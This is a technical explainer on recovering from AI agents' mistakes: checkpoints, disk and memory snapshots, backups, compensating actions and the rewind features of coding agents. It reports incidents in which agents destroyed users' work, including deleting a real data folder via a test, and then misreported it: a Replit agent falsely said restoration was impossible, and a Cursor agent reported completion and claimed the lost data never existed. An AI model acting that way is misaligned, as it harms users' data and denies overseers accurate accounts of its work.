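# Undoing what AI agents do: checkpoints, snapshots, backups and their limits

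## What does it take to undo something an agent did?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and then choosing the next action. Each action is called a tool call. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, similarly defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it run code, call outside services or message other agents. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, reads that text, runs the command or sends the request it contains, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.

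Some of these actions turn out to be mistakes, and undoing them means restoring whatever the tool calls changed. One task can change things in several places, each with its own means of recovery or none.

A small web shop will serve as the example throughout. Its owner tells an agent to retire the old discount codes, and the agent takes five steps:

1. It edits the file that lists the codes accepted at the checkout.
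2. It deletes a folder of old campaign pages with a shell command, a typed instruction that the operating system carries out directly.
3. It deletes the rows for those codes from the shop's database.
4. It deploys the new version of the shop, which means putting the changed software on the live server.
5. It emails 40 customers to tell them that their codes have expired.

Then the owner finds out that those 40 codes were valid until the end of the year.

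### Where the changes are

A system's state is everything it holds at a given moment. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the state that an agent works on into two parts. Local state is the files and running programs on the machine where the agent acts. Remote state is held by services that the agent can reach only by sending requests, such as a hosted database or a calendar. The agent's context is separate from both. It consists of the instructions, earlier actions and results that the harness feeds to the model at every turn.

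Deleting the agent's last messages changes only the context. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a menu option called "Restore conversation" that goes back to an earlier message and keeps the current code. If the shop's owner chose it here, the folder would still be gone, and the agent would continue with no record in its context of deleting it.

Conversely, restoring files does not restore the programs that were using them, as Guo and colleagues point out. A web server that read the list of codes when it started will go on using the list in its memory, even after the file is restored. The research system *AgentRewind* (2026) partly addresses this problem by saving the agent's context in each checkpoint, together with the contents of its workspace, the folder tree in which it works. To restore a checkpoint, the system compares the current tree with the saved one, removes files the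 agent has added since, and brings back changed and missing files.

The agent's own account of what is recoverable is a poor guide. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a database that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was working with, and then wrote, wrongly, that restoring it was impossible. Replit did reverse the deletion, using checkpoints, as its spokesman told IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*

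### Ways of putting things back

A checkpoint is a saved state that an agent's work can return to later. A snapshot is a record of a whole disk, machine or database at one moment. The dictionary of SNIA, the storage industry's trade association, defines a snapshot more generally as a "point in time copy of a defined collection of data". A snapshot can serve as a checkpoint, but many checkpoints are much smaller and hold only a few edited files.

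Copying an entire disk before every tool call would be slow and would soon fill the storage. Copy-on-write avoids this by sharing unchanged data between versions. To take a snapshot, the system records which of the disk's many small blocks are in use, without copying them. When the agent later changes a file, the system writes the new contents to a fresh block and keeps the old one for the snapshot. The space needed therefore grows with the amount of change and hardly depends on the size of the disk. Guo and colleagues use ZFS, a copy-on-write file system, for the local half of their checkpoints.

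SNIA has a separate entry for snapshots that save space by storing only the blocks that differ from an existing full copy. Such a snapshot is useless without that copy. If the disk fails, the original and its snapshots are all lost. A backup is a complete second copy stored elsewhere, so it can survive the loss of the first.

Rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state and drops all changes made since, good and bad. Restoring from a backup is usually slower, and the saved state is often older, because firms tend to make backups on a schedule rather than before each tool call. The advantage of a backup for the shop is that an administrator can unpack it alongside the live system and copy over only the missing folder.

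Unlike both of these, a compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it, such as a refund after a charge. The shop could insert the deleted codes into its database again if somebody still has them.

Meeting that condition takes most of the effort, and Guo and colleagues show one way to do it. They place a proxy, an intermediary program, between the agent and the database. When the agent asks for a deletion, the proxy sends three statements instead of one. The first copies the rows that the request is about to alter. The second is the agent's own request. The third records the keys, or unique identifiers, of the rows that the request touched. The database runs all three as a single transaction, so either all of them take effect or none does. To undo the agent's work, the proxy restores the old values and removes any rows that the agent added, starting with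 the latest request and moving backwards. It rejects in advance any request for which it has no compensating action. The result is guaranteed to be consistent only if nobody else is changing the data that the agent reads and writes, which a shop with customers at the checkout may not be able to ensure.

A simpler method works without a proxy. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC advised IT Brew's readers to use a fixed script for critical tasks, which can write an "undo file" containing either the original state or the exact inverse operation.

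### The recovery boundary

All of these methods restore some things and leave others alone. A checkpoint's recovery boundary is the set of things it restores. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 systems that save and restore agents' work, and sorts them into three kinds by recovery boundary.

Some checkpoints save only the state of the agent framework, the software library on which a developer builds the agent. That state includes the conversation, the progress of the task, intermediate results and pending steps. LangGraph, a widely used framework, saves such a record after each round of steps. A developer can return to an earlier record and continue from there, but the shop's files and database rows stay as the agent left them. The later steps then run again, including their tool calls.

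Coding agents more often save the workspace files. Cline and Hermes, two agents that Wu and colleagues studied closely, keep these copies in a shadow repository, a hidden store managed by the version-tracking program Git and separate from the project's own history. The copies generally don't include running programs, installed system software or files outside the chosen folder. Hermes also skips any file larger than 10 MB.

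The third kind saves the whole operating system or virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software). For example, the company E2B provides cloud sandboxes, which are isolated environments where agents can run programs. To save a sandbox, E2B briefly pauses it and records its disk and memory, including any running programs. Restoring starts a new sandbox from that record.

A harness often runs on one computer while its commands run in a sandbox on another. A snapshot of the sandbox then misses the conversation, so of the three, the machine does not always contain the other two.

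Beyond all three lies what Wu and colleagues call the outside world: remote services, payment systems, mailboxes, other people's records. Their model makes the point exactly. Let *P* be the set of all parts of the agent system that have a state of their own, such as the conversation, the workspace and the running tools, and let *W* be the outside world. A checkpoint covers some subset *K* of *P*, and *K* is its recovery boundary. After a rollback:

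- every part in *K* has its saved state;
- every part of *P* outside *K* has whatever state it kept, or restarted with;
- *W* is as it stands now.

Restoring a checkpoint does not change *W*, even if the checkpoint covers everything (*K* = *P*). The result can be a mix of restored and unrestored state that never existed at any one moment, so even a correct rollback can cause an agent to make mistakes when it resumes.

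The same kind of data can fall on either side of the line. If the shop's database runs inside the agent's sandbox, a machine snapshot includes the discount codes. If a hosting company runs the database, the codes belong to *W*, and the owner has to rely on the database's own recovery features. The table covers the second case, with the shop's code in the agent's workspace, inside a sandbox, and the live site running elsewhere.

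| Step | What could reach it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the file of codes | Rewind in a coding agent; workspace checkpoint; machine snapshot | Programs that have already loaded the edited file, unless the snapshot includes them |
| Deletes a folder by shell command | Workspace checkpoint, if it covers shell commands; machine snapshot; backup | The folder, if the tool tracks only its own edits |
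| Deletes database rows | Database backup; compensating action from saved rows | Later orders, if the whole database goes back |
| Deploys the new version | Deploying the previous version again | Sales already made or lost on the new version |
| Emails 40 customers | Only a compensating action: a second email | The first email |

Small design choices determine whether the folder deleted in step 2 can be recovered. Claude Code's rewind function undoes edits made with its file-editing tools but, according to Anthropic's documentation, does not track files changed by shell commands, so the folder would stay deleted. Cline's *Checkpoints* documentation describes a snapshot of the project files after every file change and every command, so the snapshot taken after step 1 would still contain the folder if it belongs to the project.

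No mechanism in the table can recall the emails. Anthropic used an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action, and estimated from a sample of nearly a million tool calls that such actions make up 0.8% of calls on its public API. The estimate is rough because Claude did the classifying, all the traffic came from one provider, and long coding jobs with many small edits weigh heavily in a count of single calls. Even at 0.8%, a task of 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one irreversible call if they fell at random. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the real share of tasks containing one is likely lower, but it could still be well above 0.8%.

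### How much is lost, and how long it takes

Any recovery can be described by how much recent work it loses and how long restoring takes. Disaster planners have set terms for both. NIST's *RPO*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines the recovery point objective as "the point in time to which data must be recovered after an outage". Cal Poly Pomona's *General Acronyms and Definitions*, a university glossary, adds that planners always count this point backwards from the disaster. It calls the time between the disaster and the return to normal work the "recovery period".

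These definitions suit a power cut better than a mistaken deletion, because the shop stops taking orders during a power cut but continues after a deletion. Suppose the last database backup dates from 3:00, the agent deletes the rows at 10:00 and the owner notices at 15:00. Replacing the whole live database with the backup loses 12 hours of orders, seven from before the mistake and five from after it. A database that can return to any chosen moment could go back to 9:59, but would still lose the five hours of orders after the mistake unless somebody re-entered them. If the restore takes one hour, the recovery period is six hours, including the five before the owner noticed the deletion.

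### How often firms reverse what agents do

Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 79% of enterprises had needed to reverse an action taken by an AI agent. The figure comes from a press release, *New Kore.ai Survey* (2026), by Kore.ai, a company that sells a platform for building and governing agents. The polling firm Propeller Insights ran the survey for Kore.ai in May 2026, among more than 400 IT leaders at US organisations with 2,000 or more employees.

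Kore.ai's own publications define the number differently. In the report itself, *Agent Productivity Index 2026* (2026), 79% is the share of the consequential actions agents took on their own that needed manual reversal. The company's blog post *Are your AI agents production-ready?* (2026) uses the same definition but gives the figure as 79.4%. The report also gives a different range of company sizes, 1,001 to 5,000 employees. The press release gives a margin of error of 3.0 points, but a random sample of 408, the report's sample size, would have one of about 4.9.

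The press release's reading is more believable, because the survey questioned managers and did not inspect agents' logs, and its percentages are shares of respondents, according to a note at the end of *Agent Productivity Index 2026*. On that reading, roughly four in five of about 400 IT leaders, all with agents in production, reported at least one reversal. This suggests that reversals are common among large firms that use agents, though the survey's sponsor sells a remedy. The survey does not give a rate of error per action.

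Of the same respondents, 24% said full recovery from an agent failure took under an hour, 46% said one to four hours, and 30% said longer, in some cases up to three days. Half said they detected malfunctions within one to four hours, and a third said it took them four to eight.

In surveys, "rollback" can also mean taking an agent out of service, which leaves its earlier changes in place. The trade publication CX Dive reported on a survey of more than 2,500 senior decision-makers by the communications company Sinch, in which three-quarters of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent in this sense.

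## What does the rewind function in a coding agent restore?

Several widely used coding agents have a rewind function that restores files to how they were earlier in a session. Whether it can bring back the shop's deleted folder depends on how the agent saves files. Claude Code copies individual files just before its own editing tools change them. Cline and Hermes record the project folder in a shadow repository. Cline does this after the agent acts, while Hermes does it before.

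### Copying each file before an edit

Anthropic explains Claude Code's method in its documentation for developers:

1. The user sends a prompt, which marks a checkpoint.
2. The model calls one of three editing tools (Write, Edit or NotebookEdit), and the call names the file to change.
3. Claude Code copies the file as it stands and then makes the edit.
4. On a rewind, Claude Code writes the old contents back and deletes any files that it has created since the checkpoint.

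To rewind in Claude Code, the user types `/rewind` or presses Esc twice, picks an earlier prompt and chooses to restore the code, the conversation or both. Restoring only the code leaves the agent with a conversation about edits that no longer exist. The options for restoring code appear only if Claude Code captured an edit after the chosen prompt. If the agent only ran shell commands after that prompt, the user can restore only the conversation.

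Because checkpoints exist only at prompts, the user cannot rewind to the middle of a turn. If the agent makes 30 edits in response to one prompt, restoring the code to that prompt undoes all 30.

Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. By default, it deletes a session's copies about 30 days after the session last saved one, though the user can set a longer period. Until then the shop's owner could close the session, resume it later and still rewind.

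Shell commands are the largest gap in what rewinding restores, because a command such as `python cleanup.py` could change any file on the machine, while an editing tool call names its file in advance. The one exception is a file that an editing tool in the main conversation has already modified. Claude Code has a full copy of the earlier version, so rewinding also removes any later changes a shell command made to that file.

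Anthropic lists three more gaps:

- **Subagents.** A subagent is a second agent that the first one starts for part of a task. Rewinding does not restore most subagents' edits, even when they use the same editing tools. The exception is a skill, a packaged set of instructions, that runs as a subagent in the foreground during the user's own turn.
- **Other sessions and manual edits.** Claude Code normally doesn't capture changes that the user or a parallel session makes. If they change a file that this session has also edited, a rewind can overwrite their work.
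- **Linked files.** A symbolic link is a file name that points to another file, and a hard link is a second name for the same data. Claude Code skips both and reports how many files it left alone. Before version 2.1.216, a rewind wrote and deleted through such links, so it could alter a file somewhere else on the disk.

Linked files are common in some projects. The package manager pnpm, for example, puts hard links in the project folder, and some developers keep their configuration files in one place and link them into each project.

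### Recording the project in a shadow repository

A shadow repository detects which files a command changed, even if they weren't known in advance, by comparing the project folder before and after the command runs. This relies on three kinds of Git object.

Git stores the contents of each file as an object and names the object with a hash, a fingerprint computed from those contents. This is called "content-addressed" storage. Files with identical contents have the same hash, so Git stores those contents only once. A second kind of object, the tree, represents a folder and lists the name and hash of each file and subfolder in it. A third kind, the commit, records the time and points to the top folder's tree and to the previous commit.

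Suppose the shop's project has 2,000 files and the agent edits `config/codes.json`. The next commit adds four objects: the new file contents, a new tree for `config`, a new tree for the top folder and the commit itself. The other 1,999 files keep their old hashes, so Git stores nothing new for them. If the agent deletes a file, the next tree no longer lists it, but the previous tree still does. Git restores the file by reading the earlier commit and writing out the contents it points to.

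Cline's checkpoints are on by default. According to its documentation, Cline makes a commit after each tool use, so three edits in a row create three restore points. The user can restore the files, the conversation or both. In *Cline's Backroom Git*, the developer Buzunov traced these checkpoints on his own machine. He used a commit hash from Cline's task logs to find the hidden repository that holds them, which was in the editor's storage folder. He could then use ordinary Git commands to list every file that had changed during a task.

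Cline may save checkpoints less often than once per tool use. Releasebot's *Cline Release Notes* (2026) includes a September fix that disables the "Reset Code" button when a message has no checkpoint, which suggests that Cline saves one checkpoint per message.

Another fix that month shows that whole-folder snapshots can be slow. Cline had been recomputing the hash of every file outside the project's own Git history each time the user sent a message. In projects with large folders of such files, this delayed every message by seconds to minutes. Cline now keeps an index so that Git can skip files it has already processed.

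According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, the company's general-purpose agent, Hermes, saves a checkpoint of the project before it uses either of its two file-writing tools or runs a shell command it recognises as destructive, such as `rm`, `mv`, `sed -i` or `git reset`. It makes at most one checkpoint per folder per turn.

The timing of snapshots matters for work the user does by hand. If the user types a paragraph and the agent's next command destroys it, a snapshot taken just before the command contains the paragraph, but one taken after the agent's previous action does not. Hermes takes a snapshot beforehand only for commands on its list, and only for the first trigger in a turn. A script that deletes files internally would not trigger a checkpoint.

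Hermes also has tighter limits than Claude Code:

- Checkpoints are off by default. Nous Research explains that most users never roll back and that the stored copies take up considerable space.
- Hermes keeps 20 checkpoints per project and 500 MB in total, and by default removes projects that it has not touched for seven days.
- Besides files over 10 MB, it skips whole folders with more than 50,000 files.
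- If commands run in a container, a common kind of sandbox, Hermes takes no checkpoints of the files there.
- If a snapshot fails, the agent's action goes ahead anyway.

Users who rely on Hermes checkpoints would do well to list them before starting a risky task.

### One session in both designs

Suppose the shop's owner asks the agent to retire the old codes and add a software package for handling dates. The agent edits `codes.json` with its editing tool and deletes the `campaigns` folder with `rm -r`. Next it runs `npm install`, the usual command for adding a JavaScript package. This lists the package in `package.json` and `package-lock.json` and downloads its files into the `node_modules` folder. Meanwhile the owner corrects a phone number in `footer.html` by hand.

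The owner then decides to go back to the state just before the prompt. Assume that each tool has a checkpoint from that moment.

| Change | Claude Code | Cline | Hermes, default | Hermes with `--all` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's edit to `codes.json` | Reversed | Reversed | Reversed | Reversed |
| `campaigns` folder, deleted by shell | Stays deleted | Comes back | Unclear | Comes back |
| Two package lists | Stay changed | Reversed | Stay changed | Reversed |
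| Files in `node_modules` | Stay | Probably stay | Stay | Stay |
| Owner's edit to `footer.html` | Kept | Lost | Kept | Lost |

Claude Code reverses one of the agent's three actions. Cline reverses nearly everything, including the owner's correction, because it returns the project to the snapshot regardless of who made each change. It would also undo another agent's work in the folder.

Hermes tries to tell the two apart. Whenever one of its file-writing tools succeeds, it records a hash of what the tool wrote. On a rollback, it skips any file that doesn't match that record, on the assumption that the user has edited it. The phone number therefore survives. But `npm install` changed the package lists without using Hermes's file-writing tools, so the rollback skips them too.

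It is unclear whether Nous Research's rule covers the deleted folder, because it refers to files whose "current contents" no longer match the record, and a deleted file has no current contents. To be sure of getting the folder back, the owner would have to use `--all`, which also overwrites the corrected phone number. Hermes takes another snapshot just before any rollback, so the owner could then recover the corrected number from that snapshot.

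The outcome changes if the owner edits `codes.json` itself by hand after the agent has edited it. Claude Code would restore the old file, erasing the owner's edit. Hermes would skip the file by default, keeping both the owner's edit and the agent's mistake.

In the shadow-repository design, rewinding past a package installation can leave installed packages that don't match the restored package lists. Hermes excludes `node_modules` from its snapshots because such folders are large and npm can download their contents again. According to Cline's documentation, checkpoints capture everything, including files outside the project's Git history, but other evidence suggests that Cline also excludes `node_modules`. Roo Code, which began as a copy of Cline's code, leaves out `node_modules`, build output, databases, logs and `.env` files, which often hold passwords. In the task that Buzunov examined,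 the agent had added a package. His list of changed files includes both package lists but nothing from `node_modules`, and his filter doesn't explain the absence because it removed only an unrelated build folder.

After this kind of restore, the lists no longer mention the new package, but its files are still installed. Reinstalling from the restored lists fixes this. Rewinding in Claude Code can produce a different mismatch if the agent edited `package.json` with its editing tool and then ran `npm install`. The rewind would restore `package.json` but not the other list or the installed files.

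### Cursor and Gemini CLI

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, works much like Claude Code. According to Cursor's documentation, the agent automatically saves the state of all modified files before making significant changes, and stores these checkpoints on the user's machine, separately from Git. Users can click a checkpoint to preview the files at that point before deciding whether to restore them. According to a forum answer in *Cursor 3*, Cursor creates a checkpoint at every prompt for which the agent changes code.

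A reply to the bug report *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens* confirms that Cursor's checkpoints don't cover the effects of terminal commands. Sessions with Cursor's cloud agents have no checkpoints. According to a reply in the forum thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, this is intentional, because a cloud agent changes files on a remote machine rather than in the user's own folder.

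Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, stores snapshots in a shadow repository. Checkpointing is off by default, and the user can enable it in a settings file. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, the tool takes a snapshot when the user approves a call that modifies files, such as `write_file` or `replace`. It saves the conversation and the pending tool call with the snapshot. Restoring brings back the files and the conversation and proposes the tool call again, so the user can run, change or ignore it.

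Google gives only file-writing tools as examples of what triggers a snapshot. In the shop session, the snapshot taken before the edit to `codes.json` would also contain the `campaigns` folder, so the owner could recover it. If the agent had started by deleting the folder with a shell command, there might be no snapshot to restore.

### What ordinary Git commits add

Most software projects have their own Git repository, where developers deliberately commit their work. These commits are not tied to an agent's session and do not expire after 30 days. They cover any file the project tracks, whether a person, an editing tool or a shell command changed it. Developers can also push them to another machine, so a copy survives even if an agent deletes the whole project folder. Anthropic and Cursor tell users to keep using Git for permanent history. Nous Research recommends commits for milestones,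 with checkpoints as a safety net for the agent's edits in between.

Uncommitted work is vulnerable because Git saves a file's contents only when somebody commits the file or stages it (marks it for the next commit). Until then, the file in the folder may be the only copy. Several Git commands discard such work. For example, `git restore` overwrites a file with the last version that Git has saved, and `git clean` deletes files that Git does not track. An agent may run such commands as routine cleanup.

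The bug report *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox* documents such a loss. A user had edited about ten files without committing them and told the agent not to commit some of them. The agent ran `git restore` on a bibliography file, which kept the changes out of the commit but also erased several new entries. The user could not recover them from Git or from Cursor's history. A respondent, apparently on Cursor's staff, confirmed what the agent had done and called it a known issue. The respondent advised the user to turn off automatic approval of terminal commands, commit before giving an agent any Git task, and add a written rule against destructive commands, but said the rule was no guarantee.

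How much work survives depends on the command that was run. Razumovskiy, in *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, reported that all his uncommitted changes had disappeared during an agent session. Recovery was likely because `git stash` saves changes as Git objects before removing them from the folder. Someone replied that he should restore them with `git stash pop`, and attributed the incident to a bug in Cursor rather than to its checkpoints.

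In a third case, *Composer 2 deleted pending changes*, a user asked for only the visual changes to go into a commit and lost most of the other work from the session. The reply suggested four places to look:

- Git's log of recent positions (`git reflog`), which can lead back to commits that no branch contains any more;
- the list of stashed changes;
- `git fsck --lost-found`, which finds objects that nothing points to, including files that somebody staged but never committed;
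- the editor's own local file history.

The first three work only if Git had stored the changes as objects, so only the fourth could help with a file that nobody had staged, stashed or committed.

Some tools now protect work before a destructive git command runs. Anthropic announced in a release note that Claude Code's auto mode, in which the agent can act without asking the user to approve each action, blocks `git reset --hard`, `git checkout -- .`, `git clean -fd` and `git stash drop` unless the user asked to discard local work. Hermes takes a checkpoint before `git reset`, `git clean` and `git checkout`. Neither list includes `git restore`, the command that erased the bibliography entries. Committing before the agent starts is more dependable because it does not rely on the tool to recognise every dangerous command.

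Even regular Git commits leave out files listed in the project's `.gitignore` file, which developers usually exclude because they are large, private or easy to regenerate. In some projects, though, the ignored folders hold the only copy of users' data.

*Include `.gitignore`ed files in checkpoint* (2026), a Cursor user's own account, describes such a case. On 13 July 2026 an agent wrote a test for the user's chat application and set it to use the folder that held the real data. The test software always empties its data folder before it starts, so running the test deleted the characters the user had created, the chat logs and the private keys. The agent had only run a test command, so a reviewer checking commands for deletions would probably have approved it. Git had no copy because the folder was on its ignore list, and the user could not recover the data any other way.

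Later in the session, the agent noticed that source files it had been working on were missing. It rebuilt them and reported the milestone as complete. When the user asked about the rest of the data, the agent said the data had probably never been there. One character survived because the user had kept it in a separate GitHub repository and backed up its memory files outside the project folder.

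## How can a whole machine be put back, including its running programs?

The user who lost chat characters to a test run had no copy of them because the folder holding them was on Git's ignore list. A snapshot of the whole disk would have included them, along with system software and anything shell commands had changed. It would not have included the computer's memory, where running programs keep much of their state.

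### Why restoring the files is not enough

Suppose the shop's agent keeps a Python session open in its sandbox. It loads `codes.json` into memory, removes the 40 codes and saves the file. The owner restores the file from a checkpoint. An hour later the agent uses the same session to add a code for the spring sale, and saves again. The session writes out the list it still has in memory, so the 40 codes disappear again.

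Restoring only the memory causes the opposite problem. The session gets its old list back, but the files have changed since, so it may try to read a folder that no longer exists. Dong, Du and colleagues therefore argue in *DeltaBox* (2026) that files and memory have to be restored together. The coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands use Git to reset the project in the sandbox, which restores the files but not the state of running programs.

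Without a saved copy of the memory, going back means restarting the programs and repeating every earlier action. When Dong and colleagues tested this, it took 14.2 seconds on average. Copying the files took only 4% of that time, restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took 45%, and repeating the actions took 51%. Repeating actions is also risky if one of them had an external effect, such as sending an email.

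### Saving the disk

A layered file system puts a writable layer on top of a read-only one. Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays* describes a version made for agents, in which the original folder is the read-only base and all changes go into a separate "delta layer". Programs see the two layers as one folder. When the agent first edits a file from the base, the file system copies the file to the delta layer and changes the copy. When the agent deletes a file from the base, the file system adds a marker to the delta layer that hides the original. Discarding the delta layer undoes all the agent's changes to the folder.

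Linux's standard layered file system, OverlayFS, has two drawbacks for frequent checkpoints. Changing one line of a large file can copy the whole file. The set of layers is also fixed once the file system is mounted (attached), so adding a layer means detaching the file system first, which is impossible while a program has files open on it. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gave up OverlayFS after a few weeks. According to *Blockdiff* (Alberti, 2025), it did so partly because of the remounting, and partly because users who ran Docker containers inside Devin's machine needed 17 times more storage and their containers ran six times slower.

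Cognition now takes snapshots one level lower, at the blocks of the disk. Devin works in a virtual machine, and the host computer stores that machine's entire disk as one large file. The host's file system has a map of where each part of that file is on the physical drive. A copy-on-write copy starts as a second map pointing to the same places. When Alberti copied a 128 GB disk, a full copy took 24.5 seconds and a copy-on-write copy took 0.008 seconds.

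Cognition's tool, blockdiff, uses the same maps to create a compact snapshot:

1. It reads the map of the original disk and the map of the disk the agent has been using.
2. Where both maps point to the same physical blocks, the contents must be identical, so the tool leaves them out without reading them.
3. It lists the remaining blocks in a small header and adds them to the snapshot, again by pointing to them where they are.

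Creating a 20 GB snapshot this way takes about 200 milliseconds, while reading or writing that much data takes about 6.5 seconds. Cognition then sends the snapshot to separate storage, which takes about ten seconds at the 2 GB per second Alberti gives. Cognition's earlier disk snapshots on EC2, Amazon's rented servers, usually took more than 30 minutes.

A disk snapshot restores only the parts of the disk it includes. An earlier Cognition design ran the copy-on-write file system ZFS inside the virtual machine, but only for the user's home folder. Rolling back therefore left newly installed system packages in place.

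A filesystem-only snapshot contains no memory, so the machine has to restart from the restored disk. E2B offers these snapshots as an option. According to its *Filesystem-only snapshots*, they are smaller and quicker to take than full ones, but the restart takes several seconds and any service in the sandbox has to be started again. The restart might help the shop's owner, because it would end the Python session and clear the shortened list from memory. The agent would also lose any unsaved results.

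### Saving the memory

CRIU, short for Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace, is a Linux tool that saves individual running programs, or processes. It takes control of a process through a debugging interface and inserts a small piece of code. This code copies out the memory from inside the process, according to Red Hat's *CRIU*. The memory makes up most of the saved data, and separate files record the process's open files, permissions and processor register contents. CRIU then removes the inserted code. To restore, it creates new processes and turns them into the saved ones.

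CRIU records which files a program has open and reopens them by their paths, so those files must still exist there in the right state. By default, CRIU ends the program after saving it. An option leaves the program running, but CRIU's manual calls this "pretty dangerous", because the program may then delete files or change network connections that a later restore depends on. Anyone who uses CRIU for rollback therefore needs a matching snapshot of the disk.

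A virtual machine snapshot saves the operating system and every running program at once. Firecracker, Amazon's open-source program for running small virtual machines, pauses the machine and writes one file with the memory and another with the state of the processor and simulated devices. The user is responsible for copying the disk, according to Firecracker's documentation. If the user copies it after the machine resumes, the saved memory and disk come from different moments, which is the same problem as with the Python session.

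Firecracker can also save only the memory that has changed since the last snapshot. These partial snapshots cannot start a machine until the user has merged them, in order, into the first full one. Resuming is fast because Firecracker loads each piece of memory only when a program first needs it. The memory file must therefore stay intact while the restored machine runs.

Making a full copy of a machine can involve moving a lot of data and take a long time. The software company Cortex started with full copies and calculated that a sandbox with 16 GiB of memory and a 128 GiB disk could require moving about 144 GiB in the worst case. As a rule of thumb, E2B says pausing a sandbox on its service takes about four seconds per GiB of memory, and resuming takes about one second. A sandbox with 8 GiB of memory would therefore need around half a minute to pause.

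| Method | What it saves | What it leaves out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered file system | Changed files | Memory | May copy a whole file at its first edit |
| Disk snapshot with blockdiff | Changed blocks of the disk | Memory | About 200 ms for 20 GB |
| CRIU | Memory and open-file list of chosen programs | Contents of files on disk | About 350 ms to save and 100 ms to restore in Dong and colleagues' tests |
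| Virtual machine snapshot | Memory and devices of the whole machine, plus the disk if copied at the same moment | Everything outside the machine | About 4 s per GiB of memory to pause and 1 s to resume at E2B |

### DeltaBox: saving only what changed

Alberti ended his account with problems that Cognition had not solved in June 2025, including how to swap a disk while the machine is running and how to save memory without copying all of it each time. DeltaBox, a research system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei, does both for part of a machine.

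Its design is based on Dong and colleagues' measurements of how much changed in a sandbox at each step of an agent's work. On average, a step altered 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file system, which would be about 500 KB of 10 GB of files. A system that copies everything at each checkpoint therefore spends nearly all its time copying data it already has.

DeltaBox combines a modified OverlayFS with an operation called fork, which Linux uses to duplicate a process. The duplicate shares its memory with the original by copy-on-write. The process that DeltaBox duplicates is the worker, which carries out the agent's actions inside the sandbox. A checkpoint has four steps:

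1. The worker finishes an action and stops, with no file half-written, while the model is generating its next reply.
2. The worker forks. DeltaBox freezes the duplicate and keeps it in memory as a template for this checkpoint.
3. The file system makes its current writable layer read-only and adds an empty writable layer on top.
4. In the background, CRIU saves the process as a fallback.

Steps 2 and 3 operate on the same state because the worker does nothing between them. DeltaBox makes the checkpoint available for restoring only at the end, so a crash partway through cannot leave an incomplete checkpoint that looks usable.

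To restore a checkpoint, DeltaBox ends the current worker and switches the file system to that checkpoint's layers, with a fresh writable layer on top. It then forks the frozen template to make a new worker, which receives its next command only after the files are in place. Switching the file system takes 0.19 milliseconds however far back the checkpoint is, because the old layers are still there and nothing needs copying. Unlike the standard OverlayFS, the modified version can switch layers without detaching the file system or closing open files.

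Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox on tree search, in which an agent tries one fix for a bug, returns to an earlier state and tries another. The bugs came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in open-source Python projects. They compared DeltaBox with systems that included E2B's software, which they ran on their own server, and CubeSandbox, another sandbox system based on virtual machines. They recorded searches by the model Qwen3-Coder-30B and replayed them on each system. Each search had 30 rounds, with about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores.

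| System | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox, template still in memory | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| DeltaBox, CRIU fallback | 10.83 ms | 9.29 ms |
| E2B, self-hosted | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |

Saving and restoring took 39–51% of the total time on E2B and CubeSandbox, and 1–2% on DeltaBox. The agent did not wait for DeltaBox's checkpoints, because they finished in the time the model needed to reply. E2B took one second per save, which is less than its documentation suggests, probably because the researchers used incremental snapshots and a fast local drive.

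The developers took these measurements of their own system, though they have published the code. The systems compared also differ in how much they restore. E2B and CubeSandbox restore a complete virtual machine, and more than half of their restore time was spent waiting for the agent inside it to respond again. DeltaBox leaves the machine running and replaces only the worker and the project's files, so the operating system's kernel and all files outside the project folder stay as they are. If an agent changed a system setting, DeltaBox's rollback would not reverse the change, whereas E2B's would.

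The fastest restore also requires a worker with a single thread (one line of execution) and no child processes. If the agent has left a test server running, DeltaBox skips the template and uses CRIU, which can save the whole group of processes. The 9.29 milliseconds in the table comes from cases where the template was no longer in memory, so restoring a busy server could take longer.

An owner who wants to undo one mistake will hardly notice whether the restore takes two milliseconds or half a second. The speed of saving matters more, because the system has to save before anyone knows which action will be the mistake. At E2B's measured speed, a checkpoint after each of 100 tool calls would add nearly two minutes of waiting. DeltaBox is fast enough to checkpoint after every call, though doing so uses more memory. Without any limits, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints.

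DeltaBox can limit this by removing the templates that have gone unused longest and using CRIU for those checkpoints instead. It can also skip the full checkpoint after any command on a fixed list of commands that only read files, such as `grep` and `cat`. These accounted for 77% of checkpoints in one test. To return to a skipped point, DeltaBox restores the last full checkpoint before it and reruns the reading commands. If a listed command does change a file, DeltaBox still saves the file layer, so the change is not lost.

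### Snapshots in hosted products

E2B's customers can take a snapshot of a running sandbox with a single call. E2B suggests taking one before a risky operation, such as running untrusted code or changing the structure of a database. A rollback starts a new sandbox and leaves the original running until the owner shuts it down, so a program that the agent started there may continue to do damage.

E2B can also pause a sandbox automatically when its time runs out, if the developer has chosen this instead of the default, which is to delete it. In rare cases, the server stays busy with an earlier snapshot for about two minutes. E2B then saves only the disk, and the sandbox restarts when it is next resumed. The sandbox's event log shows which kind of pause took place.

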